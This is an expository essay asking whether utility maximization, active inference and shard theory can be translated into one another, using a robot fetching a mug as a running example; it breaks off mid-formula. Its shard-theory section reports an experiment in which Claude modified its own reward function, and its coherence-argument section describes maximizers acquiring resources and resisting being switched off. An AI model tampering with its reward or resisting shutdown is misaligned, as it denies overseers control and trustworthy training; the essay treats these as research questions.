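# Can utility maximization, active inference and shard theory be translated into one another?

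## What are utility maximization, active inference and shard theory?

Utility maximization, active inference and shard theory are three frameworks for describing what an agent wants and why it acts as it does. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a trained neural network. Utility maximization comes from economics and decision theory. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, mainly from the work of Karl Friston at University College London. The agent predicts the observations it prefers and then acts to make those predictions come true. Shard theory is newer and less formal. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making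 AI systems pursue what people intend. They proposed that a trained agent has many learned influences on its decisions, each active only in some situations.

Researchers apply all three to the same kinds of system, so it is natural to ask whether they are rival theories or different wordings of one theory. A single example is enough to show how each of them works. A robot stands in a hallway and must fetch a mug. The mug is in the kitchen or in the study, with equal probability, and the robot has enough battery to enter one room only. Before it sets off it can look once, at a small cost in battery, with a camera that indicates the correct room 85 times in 100. The example is a tamer version of the Tiger Problem, which Sutton and Barto use in the teaching slides for their textbook on reinforcement learning: two doors, a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other, and the option of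 paying a little to listen first. (When the robot "believes" something below, this means only that its model of the world contains a certain probability.)

### Utility maximization

For an action a, expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. Suppose that returning with the mug is worth 10, returning empty-handed is worth 0, and looking costs 1. Walking straight into either room has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Looking first, and then entering the room that the camera indicates, has 0.85 × 10 − 1 = 7.5. The robot looks. If the cost of looking rose above 3.5, it would walk straight in. The look is worth something here only because it improves the later choice, and a robot that already knew where the mug was would pay 1 and get nothing for it.

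Where do the numbers come from? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, that is, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and asked what those preferences must be like for a utility function to exist at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions, usually known as the vNM axioms:

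- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A to the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. It does not matter what C is.

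Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does.

Continuity lets us measure utilities. Suppose the robot could also bring back a glass, which is better than nothing but worse than the mug. We can set the utility of nothing at 0 and of the mug at 1. If the robot is indifferent between the glass for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of the mug and a one-quarter chance of nothing, then the glass has a utility of 0.75. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5 for nothing, the glass and the mug, without changing any of the robot's choices. Utilities are therefore fixed only up to a choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

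The distances between the numbers matter, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, staying dry with one is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the values are 8, 4 and 2 instead, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it at home has 4.4.

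All of this rests on the axioms, and philosophers dispute most of them. One objection to Continuity is that no probability of death, however small, seems worth accepting for ten dollars. The usual reply is that people accept a small risk of death when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The French economist Maurice Allais published a counterexample to Independence in 1953 that is harder to answer. Someone draws one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that the 66 tickets now pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the gamble for $2,500. Since the 66 tickets pay the same under both options in each choice, Independence rules out the switch, and no utility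 function over the dollar prizes fits both choices. People still dispute whether switching is a mistake, and whether the coherence arguments succeed in showing that an agent loses out by breaking the axioms.

### Reward over time

The vNM axioms apply to preferences over whole outcomes, but a robot acts step by step. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. At each step the agent receives a numerical reward, and its task is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. In the example, the robot gets −1 when it looks and +10 when it returns with the mug.

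Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, rests on the hypothesis that a sum of this kind can express any goal. The four axioms alone do not guarantee this. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that they yield a reward that may depend on the entire history, and that the agent can compute the reward from its most recent experience only if a further axiom holds. For example, if the goal is "bring the mug, unless you have bumped into the cat at any point today", the last step alone does not determine whether the robot has earned its 10.

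Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, showed how added conditions on an agent's preferences determine the form of its utility function. If preferences are memoryless, meaning that the past does not affect how the agent ranks its possible futures, the utility of a history is the reward for the present transition plus a factor times the utility of the rest. This factor can vary from one transition to another. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a designer who writes down an ordinary reward function assumes that the goal satisfies five axioms, including Completeness, and therefore excludes any goal with two options that the agent cannot compare.

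The robot also cannot see which room the mug is in, so it does not know which state it is in. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this situation by giving the agent only observations that depend on the hidden state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods from operations research to the problem of acting well in such settings. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and uses it to choose actions. Our robot starts with a probability of one half for each room, and after the camera indicates the kitchen, its belief in the kitchen is 0.85. Sutton and Barto warn that policies without memory, which treat the current observation as if it were the state, can perform badly. For example, the robot's camera would soon show a stretch of corridor that looks the same wherever the mug is,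 and without memory the robot would lose what it had learned from the earlier observation.

### Active inference

An active inference agent also faces a POMDP. The formulas below follow *Active inference* (2019), by Sajid, Ball, Friston and colleagues, which gives an accessible account for discrete states and time steps.

The agent carries a generative model, which is a joint probability for observations and hidden states, P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s). For the robot, P(s) gives one half to each room, and P(o | s) contains the camera's accuracy of 0.85. The surprise of an observation is −ln P(o), so improbable observations have high surprise. It is a technical quantity and has nothing to do with a feeling of astonishment. To compute it, the agent has to add up P(o, s) over every possible hidden state. This is trivial with two rooms and hopeless in most realistic settings, and so the agent works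 instead with an approximate belief Q(s) and a quantity that it can compute, the variational free energy:

F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)] = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise, and equals it exactly when Q(s) is the correct Bayesian belief P(s | o). The agent perceives by lowering F.

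When the camera indicates the kitchen, the surprise is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms), because each indication had a probability of one half. If the robot keeps its old belief of one half for each room, F is 1.03. If it raises its belief in the kitchen to 0.85, F falls to 0.69, its minimum.

F concerns observations that have already arrived. To plan, the agent needs a score for observations still to come, and this is the expected free energy, G. For a policy π, which in this formulation is a fixed sequence of actions,

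G(π) = − E[ln P(o | C)] − E[information gain]

The averages are over the observations the agent predicts under the policy. The preference distribution, P(o | C), represents the agent's goals by giving high probability to the observations it seeks. Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the hidden state. The formula is exact if the agent's approximate beliefs are the correct Bayesian ones, and otherwise gives a lower bound. Lower G is better, so a good policy leads to preferred observations, informative ones, or both.

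The robot's preference distribution gives 0.9 to a gripper with the mug in it and 0.1 to an empty gripper. The robot can either wait and then enter the kitchen, or look and then enter the kitchen. Both plans are fixed sequences, so the predicted chance of getting the mug is one half under each. But looking reduces the robot's uncertainty about the mug from 0.69 nats to 0.42, which lowers G by 0.27. Looking therefore scores better, unless the robot's preferences also favour a full battery strongly enough to outweigh those 0.27 nats.

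The robot then plans again with its new belief. If the camera indicated the kitchen, G is now about 0.01 for entering the kitchen and 1.55 for entering the study. Sajid and colleagues convert such scores into action probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates −γG for each policy, where γ is the precision, and divides each result by their sum. At a precision of 1, the robot enters the kitchen about 82% of the time, and at higher precision it almost always does.

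G can also be written as the divergence between predicted and preferred observations plus the expected ambiguity, which is high where observations reveal little about the hidden state. A robot with this objective avoids searching in the dark if it can search with the lights on.

Sajid and colleagues report an argument by contradiction for minimizing expected free energy. An agent that minimizes free energy must expect itself to choose policies that minimize it in future. Otherwise it would infer and pursue some other policy, which contradicts the assumption that it minimizes free energy. They concede that the argument leaves open how to construct the expected free energy. Beren Millidge and colleagues proposed a version without the ambiguity term, and agents that use it do not seek information. Sajid and colleagues keep the term because they want to model curious agents. That is reasonable,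 but it means the robot's curiosity comes at least partly from a modelling decision, not from the mathematics alone.

The preference distribution, which describes what the agent wants, belongs to the agent and not to its surroundings. A reward signal, if there is one, is just another observation, about which the agent may or may not have preferences. Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their preferences from the outcomes they discover they can bring about, so an agent settles into a niche even if it would score badly on an outside observer's reward function.

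Active inference is based on a wider claim, the free energy principle. The principle starts from the fact that anything that lasts stays within a small part of the states it could occupy. A human body, for example, stays close to 37 degrees and soon dies if it drifts far from that. The states a system stays in are probable for that kind of system, so they have low surprise under a model that describes it, and a system that persists will look as if it were keeping its surprise low. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and a system can lower free energy by revising its beliefs to fit its observations or by acting so that its observations fit its beliefs. Friston states the principle for random dynamical systems, with statistical mechanics as the underlying physics. The principle alone does not give a robot a generative model of two rooms or a preference for mugs. Someone has to specify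 those, or the robot has to learn them.

### Shard theory

Shard theory starts from training. Its founding texts are *Shard Theory*, a series of posts by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022). *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from Turner's institute at the time, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), defines shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. In its example, a person sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, which triggers credit assignment, the process that picks out which earlier thoughts led to the reward. Thoughts such as "tell a joke" or "spend time with this friend" become stronger and more general. After enough of these episodes, the person has a friendship shard, which affects decisions when friends are around or in mind.

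In the robot's case, a person presses a reward button during training whenever the robot puts a mug on the table. Each press changes the robot's neural network so that the actions it has just taken become more likely in similar situations. After thousands of presses, the network may contain one influence that turns the camera when the robot is in a hallway with no mug in view, and another that moves the gripper towards mug-shaped things. In our example, the hallway activates the first influence, and the robot looks because looking came before reward in similar hallways. In a warehouse, its behavior would depend on which influences the warehouse activated.

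Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that this robot wants the button pressed, and much of shard theory depends on this denial. He claims that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that reward is not a kind of utility, because it does not express how good an outcome is. Instead, reward "chisels" patterns of computation into the network. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes it much less obvious why an agent should want more of it.

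Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such. Training also selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with the reward. If the robot gets a reward only on reaching the goal, and the goal is the only red object nearby, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Reinforcement learning has been proven to converge to the reward-maximizing policy, but only under conditions that no real robot could survive, such as trying every action. A robot that already cares about putting mugs on tables, and is clever enough to understand the button, also has a reason not to press it, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

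These arguments are stronger as claims about what training need not produce than as forecasts of what it will produce. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the environment. In a later post on his website, he withdrew one argument, which assumed that an agent early in training knows nothing of reward and so has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Large language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. His published test is whether an agent gives up the task for a higher reward signal in over 70% of cases across varied tasks, and also tries to influence the signal itself. In support of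 his prediction, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence about tampering by one model, and he acknowledges that it does not show whether a model chooses its ordinary actions for the sake of reward.

Shard theory has no agreed equation for the strength of a shard in a given context, or for how several active shards combine into one action. The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* page describes it as a research program still working towards a mechanistic account. The page also says that large networks may contain shards sophisticated enough for researchers to model as players in a negotiation, and that this might explain why people act against their better judgement (akrasia). But if a robot has a mug shard and a battery-saving shard, the theory can't predict which will prevail unless someone measures the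 shards or adds further assumptions.

### Behaviour or machinery

One can read each framework as a description of what an agent does or as a claim about what goes on inside it.

For utility maximization this is an old dispute. Some economists hold that a preference is a disposition to choose, so Completeness holds automatically, because the agent always ends up choosing something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and an agent may well have no judgement about some pairs. The vNM theorem does not settle the dispute, because it shows that a suitably consistent agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, not that the agent has a utility function inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the missing premise the Reality Condition. It reports the objection of Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda and others that the same agent can also be described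 as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability and as not maximizing expected utility. The robot that looks before it walks could be computing 7.5 and 5 and comparing them, or it could be following a rule that a programmer wrote in one line.

The two readings of active inference are different enough to count as separate ideas. The first is an architecture for an agent that does approximate Bayesian inference, plans by inference over its own future actions, and stores its preferences as a distribution over future observations or states. An engineer can build a robot like that and compare it with a robot of another design. The second is a theory of agency, part physics and part norm, about what anything must do to count as an agent and to go on existing. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook has a "low road" to the first and a "high road" to the second, but elsewhere in the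 literature readers often have to work out which one is meant. A robot with no generative model in its software could still conform to the theory of agency, and its success or failure would tell us little about whether the architecture is a good one. Similarly, the claim that human brains implement the architecture is much stronger than the claim that people, being living organisms, fall under the theory.

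Shard theory is mostly about mechanisms, since credit assignment and the strengthening of computations happen inside a brain or a network, but its central texts also make claims about behaviour. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" only by its choices. It reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. His claim that reward chisels computations into a network, however, is about the network's internals. He also grants that different motivations can produce identical behaviour, and that even when a language model writes about "getting higher reward", it may be loosely describing doing well. So the robot that turns its camera in the hallway may have a shard for looking, but nobody could establish this by watching it fetch mugs. They would have to find the part of the network responsible, change it, and see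 whether the robot stops looking.

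## What would count as a translation, and why is the easiest kind uninformative?

The robot in the hallway looks before it walks, and each framework can explain why. In utility maximization, looking has the higher expected utility. In active inference, it lowers the expected free energy. In shard theory, the hallway activates a learned influence that turns the camera. All three explanations fit what the robot does today, but they may lead to different predictions about what it would do in a house with three rooms, or after an engineer has altered part of its software. Whether one explanation counts as a translation of another depends on how widely we require their predictions to match.

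A behavioural translation restates a description so that it still predicts the same actions in a given setting. An objective translation preserves the ranking of all available actions, including those the agent has never tried, even when the options or the environment change. A mechanism translation also maps the internal parts of one description onto those of the other, so that it predicts what happens when someone alters a part.

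### When are two theories the same theory?

Physics has an older version of this problem. Newton calculated a body's motion from the forces on it. Lagrange used a single function related to the body's energy, and in standard cases his method gives the same motion. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) reviews the criteria philosophers have proposed for deciding whether two such formulations are the same theory. The weakest is empirical equivalence, which requires only that the theories apply to the same cases and make the same predictions. Hans Reichenbach and some other twentieth-century philosophers thought this was enough, but theories can agree on every measurement and still describe very different worlds. For example, David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics arguably makes exactly the same predictions as the standard one, but its particles always have definite positions,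 while those in the standard version never do.

In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) set a stricter standard, counting two formulations as one theory if they are empirically equivalent and reinterpreting the predicates of one makes it logically equivalent to the other. He left open whether every theory has rivals that fit the same evidence but contradict the theory and cannot be made equivalent to it by such a reinterpretation. As far as the philosopher Eric Johannesson knows, the question is still open on Quine's definition.

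Clark Glymour, in *Theoretical Realism and Theoretical Equivalence*, had proposed a stricter test in 1970, called definitional equivalence. Each theory must be able to define all the vocabulary of the other, and the two theories must have exactly the same consequences once we add these definitions to them. A definition is a sentence of the form

∀x ( p(x) ↔ φ(x) )

which introduces a new word p by means of a formula φ in the old vocabulary. Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, illustrate the test with the theory of groups, which covers the whole numbers under addition, among many other things. One version of the theory has symbols for addition and for zero. Another has symbols for addition and for the negative of a number. The first version can define the negative of x as the number that gives zero when added to x, and the second can define zero as the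 number that changes nothing when added. So these are two versions of one theory.

Two theories can agree on all the data and still fail the test. In an example adapted from Barrett and Halvorson, a box holds exactly one marble. According to the first theory, the marble is red and blessed. According to the second, it is red and may or may not be blessed. The marble is visibly red, but no instrument can detect blessedness, so both theories predict the same observations. They are not interdefinable, because every condition that the first theory can state about its marble is definitely true or definitely false, so none can stand in for a property that the second theory leaves open. The pair still meets Quine's criterion, because replacing "red" with "red and blessed" throughout the second theory turns it into the first. Barrett and Halvorson consider his criterion too liberal for reasons like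 this.

The philosopher John Norton, whose argument Weatherall reports, would probably reply that blessedness is superfluous and that we should prefer the theory that doesn't assert it. That is a good reply about marbles but a much weaker one about agents, because an engineer can open up a robot and inspect the insides that are hidden from someone who only watches it.

Definitional equivalence applies to theories written in first-order logic, and physicists and economists rarely write theirs that way. Glymour therefore derived a looser requirement from it: we must be able to convert any model of one theory (roughly, a complete description of one possible situation) into a unique model of the other, and back again. He applied this to two versions of Newtonian gravity. In one, a gravitational field pulls on bodies, while in the other there is no field and bodies follow the straightest available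 paths through a curved spacetime. The predictions match, but several different fields correspond to the same curved spacetime, so we can't convert the spacetime back into a unique field. Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent.

Weatherall objected that the same reasoning would make two formulations of electromagnetism inequivalent, even though physicists use them interchangeably. One formulation uses potentials. Many potentials correspond to a single electromagnetic field, and physicists regard them all as descriptions of the same situation. Under his own criterion, formally called categorical equivalence, translating from one theory to the other and back should return the original, apart from differences that nobody considers real. The right degree of strictness is still disputed. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, argue that definitional equivalence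 is too strict and categorical equivalence too liberal.

Utilities work like the potentials. If we translate the values 0, 0.75 and 1 for nothing, the glass and the mug into another framework, translate back and get 1, 4 and 5, we have lost nothing. If we get back only their order, we have lost the relative distances between them. So before we can tell whether a translation is lossless, we have to decide which differences in the original were real.

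Even a perfect round trip does not guarantee that two theories are about the same thing. The same mathematics describes a grain of pollen jittering in water and the movement of share prices, so replacing "position" with "price" turns the first theory into the second. *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) therefore requires equivalent theories to have the same interpretation as well as matching forms. Even comparing predictions requires a way of describing the situation that belongs to neither theory, and Thomas Kuhn and Donald Davidson disagreed about whether rival theories can lack such a neutral description.

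Behavioural translation corresponds to empirical equivalence, with the agent's actions as the only data. The other two grades are closer to what Glymour and Weatherall had in mind, since they require translation in both directions to preserve particular claims.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Behavioural translation into the language of utility is always possible, and the recipe fits on one line. Take any agent whose policy determines one action after every history of observations and actions. For each history h and action a, define

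U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at every step. Any other course of action earns 0 at some step, so the agent maximizes U. (If an episode can end early, U should also stay at 0 after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise the agent might do better by departing once to keep the episode going.)

For our robot, this function gives 1 for turning the camera in the hallway, 1 for entering the kitchen after the camera has indicated the kitchen, and 0 for anything else in those situations. It gives nothing for getting the mug.

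The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in 2018 against the argument that an agent loses out by its own standards if it breaks the axioms of expected utility. According to that argument, a very intelligent agent would make no such mistakes that people could detect, so it will look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Maximizers are said to be dangerous because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without human interference. Shah accepted that the agent would look like a maximizer but denied that this implies any danger. A robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator also maximizes a utility function, the one that gives 1 for each twitch it actually makes. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes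 more likely. The twitching robot doesn't favour any outcome, and it has no reason to acquire resources or resist being switched off.

The vNM axioms allow the construction because they do not limit what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are entire histories of the world, the robot never faces the same choice twice, so nothing it does can contradict what it did before.

Grace disagrees with Shah and argues that the coherence arguments do push agents towards having goals. Another common reply is that developers train AI systems on results, so a robot rewarded when the mug reaches the table will not come out of training with an overriding preference for twitching. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed systems, and Shah also expects people to build them. But the reply depends on a premise about how people train machines that doesn't follow from the axioms.

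The claim that an agent maximizes utility becomes informative once we restrict what the utility may depend on. An Alignment Forum post, *a simple toy coherence theorem*, lets utility depend only on the state of the world at one final time. Suppose the robot can get to the kitchen or the study equally well from the front door and from the back door. If it always goes to the kitchen from the front door and to the study from the back door, then no utility function that gives the two final states different values fits both choices. A function that gives them equal values does fit, but it would fit any other behaviour too. A restricted utility function can therefore fail to fit an agent's behaviour, whereas the function U above always fits.

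Similar tricks work in the other two frameworks. An active inference robot can observe its own movements, so we can give it a preference distribution that assigns probability 0.99 to whatever movement it makes in each situation. Any other movement then scores at least ln 99, or about 4.6, nats worse on preference. With only two rooms, the most information it could gain about the mug is 0.69 nats, which is too little to change its choice. For shard theory, we can posit one shard for each situation that favours the action the robot takes there, and the theory has no equation for shard strength that would rule this out. Any behaviour can therefore be described in all three frameworks, so we learn nothing about a particular robot from the fact that its behaviour can be.

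### Wald's theorem and the trade between beliefs and desires

Writers on active inference have a more respectable argument for behavioural translation, based on the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. The theorem is about decision rules, which assign an action to each possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Given a fixed utility function, finitely many states and mild technical conditions, every admissible rule maximizes expected utility for some prior, which assigns probabilities to the states before the observation arrives.

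Suppose that the robot has already used its camera and that only the mug matters. It has four simple rules to choose from:

| Rule | Chance of success if the mug is in the kitchen | Chance of success if the mug is in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the room the camera indicates | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Always enter the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Always enter the study | 0 | 1 |
| Enter the other room | 0.15 | 0.15 |

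Following the camera is best if the robot's prior probability that the mug is in the kitchen is between 0.15 and 0.85. Above 0.85 the robot should always enter the kitchen, and below 0.15 it should always enter the study. Going against the camera does worse than following it whether the mug is in the kitchen or the study, so no prior makes going against it the best rule.

Friston and colleagues appeal to the theorem when they argue that a separate utility function is dispensable. For suitable behaviour there is always some prior under which the agent acts optimally, so a theorist can attribute the behaviour to the agent's prior beliefs. The algebra behind this is simple. After an observation o, the robot ranks its actions by the sum

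Σ P(s) P(o | s) U(s, a)

over the hidden states s. Multiply the prior probability of each state by some positive number, rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1, and divide the utilities in each state by that state's number. The ranking stays exactly as it was. Probability and utility enter as a product, and the choices reveal only the product.

Suppose that the robot enters the kitchen whatever the camera indicates. One observer infers that it gave the kitchen a probability of 0.9 from the start. A second observer infers that it started from even odds and values a mug from the kitchen nine times as much as a mug from the study. When the camera indicates the study, the kitchen scores 0.135 and the study 0.085 on the first account. On the second, the scores are 0.675 and 0.425, which have the same ratio. The two accounts would make different predictions if the robot were offered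 a fixed prize, before it looks, for naming the right room. On the first account it would name the kitchen. On the second it would have no reason to prefer either answer.

The appeal to Wald proves less than it seems to. His theorem covers only admissible behaviour. No prior over rooms can explain a robot that always goes against its camera, so we would have to change its utilities or its model of the camera. Wald's priors are also about the hidden state of the world, whereas an active inference agent represents its goals as a distribution over the observations it prefers. We can write down such a distribution, but the theorem does not show that priors about the world and preferences are the same kind of thing. The trade between beliefs and preferences also works equally well in the opposite direction, so an economist could replace unusual beliefs with unusual tastes.

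### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. The simplest is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because no action is worse than any other. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms in 2000 that addressed this problem by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin.

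Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because it concerns only the choice of zero and unit. An observer can resolve much of the rest by watching an agent that acts optimally in many environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that arises because people do not act optimally, and that more observation may not resolve.

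Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer has to find a pair for which p(R) is the person's actual policy, π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, so further observation couldn't help. Even then, every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

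A case with two actions shows how bad this is. At the end of the hallway the robot can turn towards the kitchen or the study, and it always turns towards the kitchen. Here are three accounts of why:

| Account | Reward for kitchen | Reward for study | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-maximizer | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | Goes to the kitchen whatever the rewards |

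All three accounts fit every observation, but they differ on how well the robot is doing. It does as well as it can on the first account and as badly as it can on the second, and on the third there is nothing for it to do well or badly. If you wanted to help the robot, you would clear its path to the kitchen if the first account were true and block its path if the second were.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account does not help, even though the second looks perverse and a utility function that lists every action separately looks long-winded. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy must contain enough information to compute it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code are enough to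 turn a policy into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does, together with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. That pair is therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be. The same is true of that pair with both signs reversed, and of the indifferent planner with zero reward. Reversing both signs of the pair that really describes the person also adds almost nothing to its length.

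The account of a person that we would call reasonable is probably longer than these. The amount people are willing to pay for goods shifts after they think of an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full account of a person's reward function and planner would have to record how large this effect is, and why it is larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the reasonable account is longer as a conjecture with informal support. Their other results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the program for the reasonable account is just "0". They assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number on a list, have short programs, which seems fair.

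They also report a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on how badly a helper can do when it doesn't know the true reward function. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals, and which ways of pursuing them, are sensible, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. If we assume, for example, that the robot is a perfect maximizer, we can rule out the anti-maximizer, and a preference for simple reward functions helps us choose among the remaining reward functions. But this is an assumption about the robot's machinery that we did not get from the data.

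### What a translation has to preserve

A translation tells us something about an agent only if it could turn out to be wrong. Almost any description can be made to fit the actions already recorded, so a translation has to be tested against other evidence.

A translation can be tested on options that the agent has not yet had. Suppose an observer has only seen the robot when the penalty for looking was 1, and has built the function that gives 1 for looking in the hallway. Now the battery wears out and the penalty rises to 4. On the original utilities, looking stops being worthwhile at 3.5, so the robot should walk straight into a room. The observer's function either has no entry for the new situation or, extended in the obvious way, predicts that the robot will look. An observer who already knew what the robot does at every penalty could enter the right answer, but only by copying it from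 the robot's policy. An objective translation must predict the switch in advance. To do that, it must preserve the utilities of the outcomes, up to the choice of zero and unit, because the ranking of actions can change when penalties or probabilities change.

The anti-maximizer passes this test. If we add a garage as a third option, worth 2 to the maximizer and −2 to the anti-maximizer, both will go there. They will agree in every house we could build, because reversing the rewards and then reversing the choice restores the original choice. Barrett and Halvorson describe two theories related in the same way. In both, exactly one thing exists, but it has the property p in one theory and lacks it in the other. Replacing "p" with "not p" turns each theory into the other, although they contradict each other if "p" means the same in both.

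We have to change the robots' internals to tell the maximizer from the anti-maximizer. Suppose one robot stores 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study, and its circuit selects the larger number. A second robot stores −1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study, and selects the smaller. An engineer overwrites the study's number with 2 in both machines. The first robot now goes to the study, because 2 is larger than 1. The second still goes to the kitchen, because −1 is smaller than 2. A translation between the two robots can account for this difference only if it also maps the engineer's change, so that writing 2 in the first machine corresponds to writing −2 in the second. A translation that does this is a mechanism translation, and if it is false, an engineer can discover that by testing it on the two machines.

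## When does an active inference agent act exactly like a reward maximizer?

Friston and his co-workers at first argued that a theory of behaviour could do without reward. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) tested this on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in control. A car has to park high on a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb there from the bottom of the valley. It must first back up the opposite slope and then use its momentum. A reinforcement learner can solve the problem by estimating a value function, which is the total reward it can expect from each state onward. Friston and his colleagues instead specified a probability distribution over positions and velocities, concentrated on the parking place, and computed artificial forces that would carry a passive car there. The agent spent 16 trials under these forces,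 without acting, and learned how the car moves. The researchers then removed the forces and let the agent act so that its sensations matched its expectations. It reversed up the far slope, drove to the parking place and stayed there, even in a simulated wind.

They concluded that they had no need "to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because someone still had to decide where the car should park and encode that decision in the desired distribution. The detour up the opposite slope came from the artificial forces, which the researchers had found by numerical optimization before the agent learned anything. They also accept that value and reward are not necessarily redundant concepts. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2012) gave a mountain-car agent an explicit cost function and dispensed only with the value function.

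Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) object in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* that the usual accounts of value are circular, because they define optimal behaviour as whatever maximizes value and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximizes. They replace the policy with prior beliefs about the states the agent will pass through, and argue that such beliefs can specify any optimal policy. An economist could say that this account is circular too, because behaviour fulfils prior beliefs and prior beliefs are whatever behaviour fulfils. Friston et al. would answer that learning and evolution shape the beliefs, but those processes could shape utilities too.

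In its most general form, this translation is only behavioural, because whoever gives the car the belief that it will take the best route must already know that route. An objective translation needs a rule that converts the rewards and leaves the agent to find the route.

### Turning rewards into preferences

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, use such a rule and prove when it works. (A journal version followed in 2023.) If R(s) is the reward for being in state s, the preference distribution is

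C_β(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

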